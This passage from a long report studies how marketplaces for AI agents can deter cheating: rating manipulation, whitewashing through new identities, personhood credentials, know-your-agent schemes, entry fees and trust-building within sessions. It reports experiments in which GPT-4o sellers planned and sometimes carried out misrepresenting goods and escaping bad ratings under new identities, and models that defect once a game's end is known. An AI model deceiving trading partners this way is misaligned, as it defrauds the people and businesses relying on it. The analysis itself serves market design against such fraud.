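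In the model by Gatta and colleagues, depth is supposed to prevent such a quick return, because customers give little business to an agent with only one good result. A marketplace that uses only the average lacks this protection. If the freight agent could win $10,000 of business after one small job, it would lose little more than K by betraying its customers. Forged ratings, which cost less than a cent on some ERC-8004 networks, could make the return even faster.

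Xia and Wang studied tasks that a program can check. For work such as writing or translation, a marketplace has to rely on customers' opinions, which are easier to manipulate.

### Theory and simulated sellers

Gatta and colleagues did not test their theoretical model on a real market, and they chose the values of θ, f and K for illustration. Nobody has measured these values for AI agents, so we cannot use the model to estimate how many agents would gain by cheating today. The model also assumes that ratings respond predictably to quality and that a cheat always loses its stake. If the freight agent lost its stake only half the time, the threshold for an immediate gain would fall from $8,700 to about $5,300.

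The model's customers also never learn, so they give more business to agents with better records even when those agents are the most likely to cheat. Real customers might become suspicious of everyone. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies a market whose customers take this risk into account. Some firms are always honest, while others choose whether to provide good quality and can erase their records cheaply. Pei proved that even a small share of these opportunists can eliminate the benefits a firm gets from building a reputation, if the firm stays in business long enough. The firm still has a reason to build a good record, but over its whole life it earns little more than the minimum customers could hold it to.

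*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether AI agents would see these opportunities. It simulated an online market in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, played all the buyers and sellers. Sellers earned $4 on a high-quality product they advertised honestly and $6 on a low-quality one they advertised as high-quality. Buyers could see a seller's ratings but learned the true quality only after paying.

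The researchers asked sellers about their plans before they acted. When ratings were the only safeguard, every seller planned to cheat near the end, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. About 63% planned to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity, and 23% planned to build a record on cheap sales and cheat on expensive ones. These figures measure stated plans, which may differ from what sellers did, but the researchers also report that some sellers did return strategically under new identities and sell misrepresented goods.

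In another version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 stake. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the stake if the claim was false. A seller caught this way lost $2 overall, so cheating with a stake paid less than honesty if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims.

Sales of misrepresented goods fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled, partly because buyers bought more. Each average comes from only five runs, and the number of misrepresented goods varied widely between runs.

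Lei and colleagues also put sellers under financial pressure, this time letting them message each other. With higher platform fees, sellers in the version with stakes sold no misrepresented goods. In a price war, they sold 8.0 per run, compared with 9.8 in the version without stakes.

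## Making names costly, or limiting each operator to one

Most of the simulated sellers in the last experiment planned to escape a bad record by returning under a new name. A marketplace can try to stop this without giving up ratings, either by charging for each name or by allowing each operator only one.

### Entry fees

An entry fee can replace newcomer dues. Friedman and Resnick point out that if a new name costs more than a cheat gained under the old one, starting again isn't worthwhile, so everyone can trust newcomers from the first meeting. A long registration process would also deter cheats, but it wastes people's time, whereas a payment only moves money from one person to another.

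The marketplace could return the fees to its players. Suppose it charges $20 per name and shares the proceeds equally among everyone who took part in the previous period. If a tenth of the players are new in each period, every player receives $2 per period and recovers the fee after ten periods, which is the average stay. But players who leave early lose money, and others may stay only to collect their share. An operator of AI agents could keep thousands of idle names registered for the same reason.

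If the marketplace keeps the fees or gives them to charity, nobody has a reason to linger. A single fee must then suit everyone, and Friedman and Resnick use an example to show that this may be impossible. Players stay for ten periods on average and earn about 1 point in each, so they expect 10 points from taking part. A unit of money is worth 1 point to poor players and a hundredth of a point to rich ones. Cheating a partner brings 1 extra point, as before. Different fees then have these effects:

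| Fee | What a poor player expects from joining | What a rich player gains by cheating once and buying a new name |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 points | 0.95 points |
| 10 | 0 points | 0.90 points |
| 100 | -90 points | 0 points |

A fee must reach about 111 to deter the rich from cheating, but any fee above 10 keeps the poor out. (A fee of 100 would deter the rich if a cheat always had to pay again, but it has a 10% chance of leaving first.) Newcomer dues fail in the same way when players value money equally but some have more to gain from each deal. The dues drive some honest players away, while others still find it worthwhile to cheat.

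Operators of AI agents may differ even more. Someone who starts an agent for a single $5 job will not pay $20 for a name. A company with 1,000 specialized agents would have to pay $20,000 or put them all under one name, and then buyers could not tell which agent had earned which ratings.

A cheat can also run many copies of an agent under one name. If the copies sell invented freight rates to 500 buyers at $4 each before the first bad ratings appear, the cheat makes $2,000, and a new name costs only $20. The marketplace could reduce the fee needed to deter the cheat by limiting new names to a few sales at a time, but that limit would be a form of newcomer dues, which the fee was supposed to replace.

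### Names that each person can get only once

Friedman and Resnick prefer what they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary gives each person at most one special name for each marketplace or community. The name does not reveal who the person is, and the person cannot replace it.

The intermediary has to know who is asking, but it does not need to know which name that person receives. A cryptographic method called a blind signature keeps the two apart. Friedman and Resnick compare it to putting a letter and a sheet of carbon paper in a sealed envelope. The intermediary signs the outside, and the signature passes through to a letter it has never read. The electronic version works as follows:

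1. The applicant creates a pair of linked keys. The public key will be the new name, and the private key will sign messages sent under it.
2. The applicant disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random factor, signs the request with an existing key tied to their real identity, and sends both to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks who is asking and whether that person already has a name for this marketplace. If not, it signs the disguised key and records that the person has now had their one name.
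4. The applicant removes the random factor, which leaves a valid signature on the original public key.
5. Trading partners check the intermediary's signature and confirm that messages come from the holder of the private key.

An example with small numbers shows why the signature is still valid after the fourth step. All results are remainders after division by 33. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it. The applicant wants a signature on 5 and picks 2 as the random number. They multiply 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and send the 7. The intermediary raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. The applicant divides by 2 and gets 14. Cubing 14 gives 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so 14 is a valid signature on 5. The intermediary has seen neither 5 nor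 14. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret power.

Timing can still reveal who the applicant is. If one person requests a name on Monday morning and one new name appears that afternoon, the intermediary can guess whose it is. Applicants can prevent this by waiting a random length of time before using the name.

### Why nobody has to be forced

The special names can be optional. Suppose players cheat anyone who uses an ordinary name but follow the mild rule described earlier with holders of special names, cooperating with newcomers and punishing a cheat for one period.

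A player with an ordinary name earns nothing, because both sides cheat. Everyone wants a special name, because its holder earns 1 point per meeting from the start. As with fixed names, the punishment for cheating outweighs the gain. Returning under an ordinary name to escape it would be worse, since the player would earn nothing from then on. In the earlier example without mistakes, the average payoff therefore rises from about 0.947 under newcomer dues to 1. Differences in wealth no longer matter, because nobody has to pay a fee.

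This works only if honest players can easily get a special name. If many cannot, their partners will treat them as cheats.

The marketplace must also decide how many activities each name covers. A single name for all online auctions would give buyers more history and make a ban harder to escape. But it would also connect activities that people may want to keep apart, such as selling sex toys and selling children's toys. Friedman and Resnick expect each name to cover fewer activities where privacy matters more.

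### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a modern version of this idea. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer gives a person at most one. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and the services and the issuer cannot connect these pseudonyms even if they share their data. A service can still tell whether someone has already used their credential there, so a person it bans cannot open another account with the same credential.

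A person could also use the credential to vouch for an AI agent. A marketplace would then know that a real person had vouched for the agent, and could suspend that person's right to vouch for agents if they failed to deal with harm the agent caused. It could also see when several agents belonged to the same person. Adler and colleagues expect voluntary use to be enough here too, because people with nothing to hide would vouch for their agents, and others would grow suspicious of agents that no one had vouched for.

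The credentials limit whitewashing but don't eliminate it. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single one becomes too powerful. But if a marketplace accepts credentials from five issuers, a cheat could register five times. The cheat could also move to another marketplace, where nobody could connect the new pseudonym with the old one. And because the credentials are for people, a company would need some other form of proof.

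### Know your agent

Other schemes link an agent to a verified person or company. People in the field often call this "know your agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) divides it into five checks. The first identifies who operates the agent and which legal person is ultimately responsible for it, and the last identifies who can stop the agent or settle a dispute.

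Visa and Mastercard have released tools to manage the risks of AI agents, according to Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026). PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for agents, in November. Mastercard's *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026) presents a product for payments between agents. Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026) describes pilots of know-your-agent controls at Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys unit, and the payment software companies BILL and Billtrust.

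A common standard will take longer. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International began developing one, according to TechNode's *Ant International, Visa and Mastercard develop Know-Your-Agent framework for AI payments* (2026). It should help card networks and digital wallets recognize trusted agents that make purchases for users, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). It might therefore identify the furniture importer's agent but not the seller, which was the whitewasher in that example.

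China has built a national system. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who work for organizations involved in it, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. Other schemes are only proposals. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, drafts rules for an agent registry. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes linking an agent on a blockchain to a verified user whose real identity stays hidden. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that agents do business through a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp", and prove their authority with a signed credential.

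| Scheme | What it links | Who certifies the link | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa CLI | An agent and a payment credential | Visa | New version launched in November |
| Visa, Mastercard and Ant framework | A purchasing agent and its identity | To be settled among card networks and wallets | In development |
| China's national system | An agent's key and a verified person or organization | State agencies | Built, with launch planned for the third quarter |
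| AGTP registry | An agent and a web domain, an entry in a public log, or an unproven affiliation | The platform that registers the agent | Individual draft |
| Binding Agent ID | An agent's program and a hidden but verified user | An identity check that conceals the user's details | Research proposal |
| A-corps | An agent and a legal entity | Authorities like those that certify websites | Legal proposal |

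### Verified does not mean limited to one

Most of these schemes can assure a buyer that somebody is responsible for an agent. To stop whitewashing, a scheme must also limit how many names that person can use, or reveal that two names belong to the same person.

In China's system, a person proves their identity once to the Ministry of Public Security, with a facial check. The ministry gives another agency, the State Information Center, a reference number that stands for the person without revealing their name. The center then issues a credential for each agent the person links. A marketplace that checks the credential learns that the agent is linked to a verified person, but not who that person is or which other agents they have. For ordinary marketplaces, the system neither makes names costly nor limits each operator to one.

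He and colleagues accept that a marketplace therefore cannot ban someone who keeps linking new agents. The center can cut off all of a person's agents at once, but its rules allow this only when an authorized government agency formally requests it. How a person could appeal is unsettled.

If a victim goes to court, a legal authority can order the center to reveal the reference number and then order the ministry to reveal the name behind it. He and colleagues consider this necessary because a bad rating does not compensate the victim. But few buyers would sue over a four-dollar file, so a seller who cheats many people out of small sums could continue for a long time.

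Hood's draft has a similar gap. An agent can reach the top tier by proving control of a web domain, by appearing in a public log, or by combining a domain with a blockchain address. None of these stops an operator from registering another agent, and domains are cheap. The draft does include an identifier for an agent's owner, and it provides for credit bureaus and other companies to calculate trust scores. These companies could score owners as well as agents, but the draft leaves the method to them.

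### Laws that require marketplaces to verify sellers

Some marketplaces must already find out who their sellers are. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact information of high-volume sellers. A seller is high-volume if, within a year, they make at least 200 sales of new consumer products on the marketplace, worth at least $5,000 in total.

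Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to identify a business before letting it sell to consumers, however few sales it makes. The platform must obtain the business's name, address, payment account, identity document and any trade register entry, and make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable. Small platforms are generally exempt.

Neither law has special rules for AI agents. If a company uses an agent to sell shoes on an ordinary marketplace, the company is still the seller, and the marketplace has to verify it as usual. The freight-rate seller probably falls outside both laws because it supplies data to a business, while the American law covers physical products and the European one covers sales to consumers. On a public blockchain registry, there may be no company that counts as the marketplace.

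These laws also do not limit a seller to one name. A whitewasher in the United States might stay below the threshold for verification by abandoning each account before its 200th sale. In principle, sales from all the accounts count toward the seller's total, but the marketplace would first have to discover that the accounts belong to the same seller.

### Privacy, exclusion and borrowed identities

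Verification can expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. South Korea once required large websites to verify the identity of everyone who posted on them. Its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding no convincing evidence that it had substantially reduced illegal posts. That case was about speech, and a buyer has a better claim to know whom to sue. But a small business may not want every marketplace and trading partner to know which agents it runs.

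He and colleagues argue for a compromise in which an agent has a verified operator but trades under a pseudonym. Their version protects operators from companies much better than from the state, which can order both agencies to reveal what they know. Trading partners may also guess who operates an agent from its behavior, for example if it always manages the same firm's stock.

A verified pseudonym could also stop whitewashing if each marketplace received its own permanent reference number for every person. The marketplace could then recognize a banned operator without learning their name. The ministry's service already works roughly this way, giving each organization that uses it a different number for the same person. In the agent system, however, only the center receives the number.

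Some honest people cannot get verified. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion lack an official digital identity for online transactions. They recommend accepting several kinds of proof and keeping basic services open to people without a credential. But voluntary credentials deter cheats only because buyers distrust those who lack them. A marketplace that protects people without credentials therefore also makes whitewashing easier.

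Cheats can rent or steal someone else's identity. Adler et al. cite a 2022 estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year. They worry about "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them to bots. He et al. also expect people to sell the use of their identity in the Chinese system.

The price of a borrowed identity then becomes part of the re-entry cost. If someone will lend theirs for $50, a cheat that can make $2,000 under each name will pay it. The number of accounts or agents each identity can support matters as much as its price. A borrowed personhood credential would allow one return to each marketplace that limits people to one account. In the Chinese system, a single helper who passes the facial check could link any number of agents. Regular checks that the original holder still controls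 the credential would make lending harder, but they would also burden honest users.

The certifier has the power to exclude someone from a whole market. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the right to issue names to a single issuer and auditing it, because competing issuers would have to share information about who already had a name. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers and accept that each person may obtain a few credentials. A mistaken ban also does more harm when the victim cannot start again under a new name. Temporary penalties and a right of appeal would limit this harm.

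### Making an old name worth more

*Using Identity Premium for Honesty Enforcement and Whitewashing Prevention* (Vu, Zhang and Aberer, 2014) describes a scheme that needs no certifier. Sellers can take new names freely, but their prices rise with the number of sales they complete under one name. A seller that changes its name starts again at the lowest price.

Each buyer first rules out sellers whose most recent customer appears to have been cheated. The remaining sellers bid anonymously, and the lowest bidder wins. The buyer then adjusts the winning bid according to how many sales the seller has completed, and a newcomer receives less than it bid.

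The necessary discount depends on what a seller saves by cheating. Suppose the full price is $4, a seller saves half of whatever it charges by sending a bad file, and every cheat comes to light. From the formula that Vu and colleagues derive, a suitable price after *L* completed sales is

$4 × (1 - 0.5^(*L* + 1)).

A new seller gets $2 for its first file, then $3, $3.50, $3.75 and so on, approaching $4. A seller that cheats on its third sale saves $1.75. If it then takes a new name, it gets $2 for the next file instead of $3.75, which cancels the gain, and it earns less on later sales too. Cheating therefore pays only on the last sale before the seller leaves the market. An honest seller gives up $4 in total over its career.

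False ratings make the scheme more expensive. Suppose the software that judges whether ratings are truthful is wrong up to 10% of the time, and buyers exclude a seller only after three of them have concluded that it cheated. The 0.5 in the formula then becomes

0.5 / (0.9³ - 0.1³) = 0.69.

The first sale now brings in only about $1.25, and an honest seller gives up nearly $8.80 in total. If a seller could save more than about 73% of the price by cheating, prices would have to rise without limit. The scheme therefore doesn't work against many ordinary frauds, because a seller that takes the money and delivers nothing saves the whole price. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that in a market like eBay, their scheme is practical only if each seller has few items to sell and buyers accept that the last one may be a fraud.

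Actual premiums may be far too small to deter cheating. The postcard dealer's established name earned 8.1% more than his new ones. By the same formula, a premium of that size would deter only sellers who could save about 7.5% of the price or less by cheating, even if every cheat were detected.

The scheme also needs an accurate count of completed sales. Vu and colleagues leave it to the rating software to detect sales that a seller makes to itself. If a marketplace on the Base network counted each positive rating as a sale, an operator could add a hundred from its own wallets for about 27 cents and charge almost the full price from the start.

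## Trust built inside one session, with no record

The price premium in the last scheme depends on a count of past sales, so it still needs a record. Without one, an agent that cheats can lose only what it would have gained from the rest of the session. Economists have studied since the 1990s whether that loss is enough to keep strangers honest. The classic model comes from *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1995), and *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023) restates and extends it.

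### Strangers who can stay or leave

In the model, strangers meet at random and trade. After each exchange, either partner may leave. Both then return to the pool of unmatched traders and quickly find new partners who know nothing about them. A cheat who returns to the pool looks the same as a newcomer or the person it just cheated.

Ghosh and Ray were thinking of developing economies, where people have left the villages in which everyone knew them but credit records are still poor. They cite a study of moneylenders in the Chambar district of Pakistan, who found it very expensive to check a new borrower's background. Some lenders gave new clients a small "testing loan" first.

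In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) points out a limit to Friedman and Resnick's comparison between leaving a partner and changing a name. When names carry records, a victim keeps a good record after the cheat has gone, but without records the victim has to start from nothing, like the cheat.

### Why a fresh start must be worth less

Suppose two agents regularly swap data files, and x is the share of the full file that each sends. If both are honest, each gains v(x). An agent that sends junk to an honest partner gains an extra g(x), and the partner then leaves. Both v(x) and g(x) increase with x, so larger exchanges are worth more but also more tempting to cheat on.

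Let d be the weight an agent gives to the next exchange in the session compared with this one. For a patient agent, d is simply the chance that the session will continue. If d is 0.8, a session lasts five exchanges on average. Honesty pays at exchange t if

d[Vₜ₊₁ - V₀] ≥ (1 - d)g(xₜ).

Here Vₜ₊₁ is the value of continuing with the same partner, and V₀ is the value of starting again with a stranger. Both are averages per exchange, so the formula multiplies the one-time gain from cheating by 1 - d to put it on the same scale.

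The condition fails if sessions are equally good throughout. Continuing is then worth no more than starting again, so the left side is zero and any gain from cheating is enough to make an agent cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an agent that cheats each new partner and leaves would earn 2 points per exchange, while honest agents earn 1. Wolitzky therefore concludes that no stable arrangement can have everyone cooperating from the first exchange. The victim cannot punish the cheat more harshly within the session, because the cheat can leave.

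### When both sides know the last exchange

Suppose the importer's agent tells a seller that it needs exactly ten deliveries. The seller has nothing to lose by cheating on the tenth, so a careful buyer will not pay for it in advance. The ninth delivery is then the last one that matters, and the seller has no reason to be honest about that one either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and to each earlier delivery back to the first. Ghosh and Ray note that if every session must end after a fixed number of exchanges, self-interested partners never cooperate.

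People rarely reason this strictly, and AI models vary widely. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in games that included ten-round dilemmas with a known end. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

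An operator cannot assume that the next version of a model will behave the same way. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive generations of small OpenAI models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models.

Hiding when a session will end can remove the obvious moment to cheat. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing how many there would be, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the final round. Affonso's experiment used different models and instructions, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of hiding the end.

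*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested one 32-billion-parameter model in both open-ended and fixed-length games. The model cooperated more in the open-ended games. But when the researchers announced the last round, it contributed its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested. It seemed to respond to the general description of the game without working backward from the end.

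Models designed to reason at length may be more likely to pursue quick gains. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found this in small open models, but a brief reminder to maximize the total over all rounds made several of them more likely to return cooperation. A buyer's agent might therefore do better to leave the session's length open and mention possible future orders.

### Three ways to make a new start costly

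Once a session has settled at exchanges of size x, continuing is worth v(x). Putting this into the condition gives an upper limit on the value of a fresh start. The best limit over all possible sizes is

V* = max over x of [v(x) - ((1 - d)/d)g(x)].

Ghosh and Ray proved that no arrangement based only on conduct within the session can give a new pair more than V*. Each partner must give up the difference between v(x) and V* at the start of every session. Ghosh and Ray describe three ways to create this loss.

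One way to build trust is to burn money. New partners might exchange expensive gifts that are worth less to the receiver than they cost the giver, such as engagement rings or business dinners. The waste is necessary because if two agents paid each other $10, the payments would cancel out. AI agents could destroy digital tokens instead.

Delay in finding a new partner has the same effect. A worker fired for shirking may spend months unemployed, which gives other workers a reason to make an effort. A trading group that refuses to deal with outsiders can also make it harder for a cheat to find its next partner. AI agents that can find a new partner in seconds face little delay unless a marketplace imposes a waiting period.

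Partners can also start small, trading little or nothing at first. Ghosh and Ray proved that starting small can achieve V* without gifts or delay, because the poor start to each session punishes a partner for leaving the last one.

### An example with numbers

The following functions are only an illustration and do not come from Ghosh and Ray. Let v(x) = 2x - x² and g(x) = x². A full file is then worth 1 point to each agent, and half a file is worth 0.75 because the first data are the most useful. Cheating brings an extra 1 point when the partner sends a full file but only 0.25 when the partner sends half. The formula for V* becomes

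max over x of [2x - x²/d].

The value of a fresh start is highest when x equals d, and that maximum is also d. If d is 0.8, the agents settle at 80% of the full file, which is worth 0.96 points per exchange, but a fresh start is worth at most 0.8 points per exchange. Over an average session of five exchanges, each agent gets 4 points instead of 4.8 because it has to give up 0.8 points at the start.

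If they do this by starting small, their first exchange must be worth 0.16 points instead of 0.96. Solving 2x - x² = 0.16 gives x = 0.083, about a twelfth of the file. An agent that cheats later gains 0.64 points but then loses 0.8 by repeating the small first exchange with someone new. The next exchange has a weight of 0.8, so that loss is worth 0.64 today and cancels the gain.

Delay could replace starting small if an agent without a partner had only a 50% chance of finding one in each period. With a 95% chance, delay alone could protect exchanges of at most 8% of the file, even late in the session.

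Public records that nobody can escape would allow agents to swap the full file from the beginning whenever d is at least 0.5. A cheat would gain 1 point once and lose all later trade. The two systems compare as follows:

| Weight on the next exchange (d) | Average exchanges per session | First exchange, no record | Later exchanges, no record | Value per exchange, no record | Value per exchange, permanent public records |
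|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 13% of the file | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8% | 80% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2% | 95% | 0.95 | 1 |

In each row, an agent earns 1 point less per session because there is no record. That point is the value of one full file. The loss is half the possible gain in a session of two exchanges, and a smaller share in longer sessions.

Agents could still work up to the full file without a record, but it would not be worthwhile. When d is 0.8, the temptation is greater, so they would have to start so slowly that the average value would fall to 0.75.

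### Why two partners would skip the caution

A slow start protects the market but reduces what the two trading agents earn. Suppose everyone else starts small and d is 0.8. Two new partners could agree to swap 80% of the file immediately and earn 0.96 points per exchange instead of 0.8. Neither would gain by cheating, because an agent that cheated and left would still face a slow start with its next partner.

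Every other pair has the same reason to skip the slow start. Once they all do, a cheat can leave one partner and start at 80% with the next, earning 1.6 points per exchange, and cooperation collapses. Burning money has the same weakness, since any two partners would rather keep their money and let others burn theirs.

Ghosh and Ray assume that partners can always agree on whatever suits them best, but AI agents might have less freedom. A marketplace's software could limit the first order of every session without keeping a record of earlier sessions, though partners could avoid the limit by trading elsewhere.

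### How habitual cheats can help

Partners have their own reason to start small if some of the strangers they meet will always cheat. A small exchange exposes a cheat while little is at stake, just as a testing loan exposes a borrower who never repays. Each pair then wants the caution that the market needs. The cheats also make leaving a good partner less attractive, since the next few strangers may be worse.

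In the model, trust from the first exchange is possible only if enough strangers are habitual cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma with no choice of size, at least half of them must be. A habitual cheat earns 2 points from each honest stranger and nothing from another cheat, so if more than half the strangers are honest, it averages more than 1 point per exchange, which is more than an honest agent averages in even the best session.

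That is the share among unmatched agents. The share in the whole market could be much lower, because honest agents stay in their sessions while cheats keep returning to the unmatched pool.

Fewer habitual cheats are needed to deter everyone else from cheating if partners can choose a smaller first exchange. If payoffs shrink in proportion to the size of the exchange and d is 0.9, Ghosh and Ray's conditions require at least about a third of strangers to be habitual cheats. If 40% are, two honest strangers would choose to start at about 72% of full size and then move to full size. If only 20% are, their first exchange would be so large that an agent could profit by cheating and starting over with someone new.

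Beyond that point, more cheats do not help honest agents, because honest agents then waste more exchanges finding a good partner. Ghosh and Ray proved that whenever this kind of caution lasts, it is the best the market can do under the circumstances, but the value of a fresh start is at most V*.

A similar mix can arise even if nobody is a cheat by nature. In the version without a choice of size, with d at 0.9, the market can settle with a third of the unmatched agents honest and two-thirds cheating. Each group averages about 0.67 points per exchange, so nobody gains by switching. The market can also settle with everyone cheating.

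A small test would quickly expose a model like GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, but not one like Gemini 3 Pro, which often cooperated until it knew that the game was about to end. The session must therefore also give agents that pass the test a reason to stay honest.

### When only the seller can cheat

In many purchases, mostly one side is tempted to cheat. If the importer's agent pays in advance, only the seller can cheat. With public records, a price well above cost could keep the seller honest, but without them a seller that cheats can make the same profit from its next buyer.

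The buyer can instead pay little at first and more later. Ghosh and Ray describe an extreme version in which a seller with little bargaining power works for free at first, like an apprentice, and later keeps the whole gain from the trade. A seller that cheats has to start over and work for free again. Starting over is worse for the seller when buyers bargain harder at the start, so the partners can safely make larger trades later.

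The buyer receives the discount, so it is not wasted the way burned money is. But it gives the buyer a reason to leave for another apprentice as soon as the cheap period ends. This problem does not arise in the model, which assumes that a buyer gets nothing outside its present relationship. In an open market, a buying agent could move from one introductory offer to the next, and sellers would never make the later sales that were supposed to reward them.

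### Punishment that spreads

Strangers might also cooperate without records or lasting partners if anyone who is cheated starts cheating others. The idea comes from Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). Everyone cooperates until someone cheats them, and from then on they cheat everyone they meet. Their victims do the same, until the original cheat can find nobody who still cooperates. This resembles the market-wide punishment described earlier but needs no public history.

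The number of infected agents roughly doubles each round at first, so in a market of 1,000 the punishment reaches most agents after about ten rounds. That might be soon enough to deter patient agents, but in a very large market the punishment comes too late. By Wolitzky's rough limit, the threat stops working above about 22,000 agents if agents value the next exchange at 0.9 times the present one.

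Here too, a single mistake can set off the collapse. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), by Ellison, offers a partial remedy: a public random signal that occasionally prompts everyone to start cooperating again. Cooperation then survives a small amount of error and remains nearly as valuable as before. But errors have to be rare across the whole market. Friedman and Resnick report that the best average payoff approaches 1 if errors vanish before the market grows, and 0 if the market grows while the error rate stays above zero.

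Agents that always cheat do more damage than occasional errors. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, proved that even a small share of such agents makes cooperation impossible in large anonymous markets, however patient everyone else is. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of being a habitual cheat. The most likely number of cheats is ten, but nine or eleven is almost as likely. If an honest agent starts to cheat as well, the market looks much as it would have with one more habitual cheat, so the agent suffers little. Other honest agents can reason the same way.

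Little cooperation can survive under their formula. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, honest agents could average at most about 0.25 points per exchange in that market of 1,000, and about 0.025 in a market of 100,000 with the same share of cheats, whatever strategy they use. Splitting the market into groups of roughly 100 would help, since many groups would have at most one cheat, but each agent would have fewer partners to choose from.

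Habitual cheats help in Ghosh and Ray's model because an honest agent that finds a good partner can stay with it. Here, agents meet someone new in every round, so they cannot avoid the cheats. Cooperation becomes possible again if agents can recognize each other and share blacklists, but a blacklist is a record, and a whitewasher could escape it by changing its name.

Spreading punishment also harms innocent agents when a deal fails by accident. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, studied a market in which a deal can fail even when both partners do their best. Partners can see each other's past successes and failures, so they have more information than agents without records. The model assumes that partners never settle for an outcome that is worse for both. Suppose one deal in nine fails by accident and full cooperation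 is worth 1. If cheating gains an extra 0.4, the average value is at most 0.81. If it gains 0.5 or more, cooperation is impossible.

As accidents become more common or cheating becomes more profitable, spreading punishment loses value faster than a lasting partnership does. Spreading punishment therefore suits small favors better than expensive purchases.

### Newcomer dues in every session

Burning money, waiting and starting small all serve as newcomer dues. An agent with a lasting public record normally has to go through this only once, but an agent without one has to do it again with every new partner, however honest it was with the last one.

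In the prisoner's dilemma, a slow start also wastes more than newcomer dues do. Suppose each session has a 90% chance of continuing after every exchange. If partners wait for two exchanges before cooperating, they average 0.81 points per exchange. A wait of one exchange is slightly too short to deter cheating. Varying the wait at random could raise the average to at most 0.89, compared with 0.947 for newcomer dues at the equivalent rate of turnover. Dues waste less because veterans gain part of what newcomers lose, whereas nobody gains when two strangers sit out the start of a session.

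The difference grows when sessions are short. If agents stay in the market for ten exchanges on average but have only two with each partner, d falls to 0.5 and V* falls to zero in this game. No cautious start can then sustain cooperation, and smaller exchanges do not help if the gain from cheating shrinks in the same proportion. Newcomer dues under public records could still produce 0.947, because each new partner can see an agent's record.

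Agents can reduce the loss by giving more of their business to the same partner in one session. The importer's agent might buy all its freight rates from one seller over a month instead of finding a new seller each time. This makes it harder to switch to a better or cheaper seller. The theory also assumes that the seller deals with one partner at a time, but an operator running many copies can deal with several at once. Nor does this approach help a buyer that needs only one file, since a small first order is useful only if there will be a second.

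## Escrow, stakes and checks that make a single session safe

A buyer that needs only one job can instead arrange the deal so that the seller's past matters less. Suppose the furniture importer has 1,000 shipping records with misspelled supplier names, mixed date formats and duplicates. Its agent hires an unknown agent to clean them for $10. Honest work costs the cleaner $4 in computing, and the clean file is worth $20 to the importer, or 2 cents per record.

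If the importer pays in advance, the cleaner can send the file back unchanged and make $10 instead of $6. If payment is due on delivery, the importer can keep both the clean file and the $10. The victim cannot ask a card company to reverse the payment because, as *RAILS* (2026) points out, trades between agents have no chargebacks or consumer protection.

### Splitting the job into parts

Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, looked for ways to trade safely without a third party. They proposed splitting the exchange into steps so that, at every step, each side gains more by finishing than by vanishing with what it already has.

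In the cleaning job, each remaining record will cost the cleaner 0.4 cents and bring the importer 2 cents of value. The payment still owed must lie between the cleaner's total remaining cost and the importer's total remaining value. With 500 records left, that range is $2 to $10. If less were owed, the cleaner would do better to leave, and if more were owed, the importer would.

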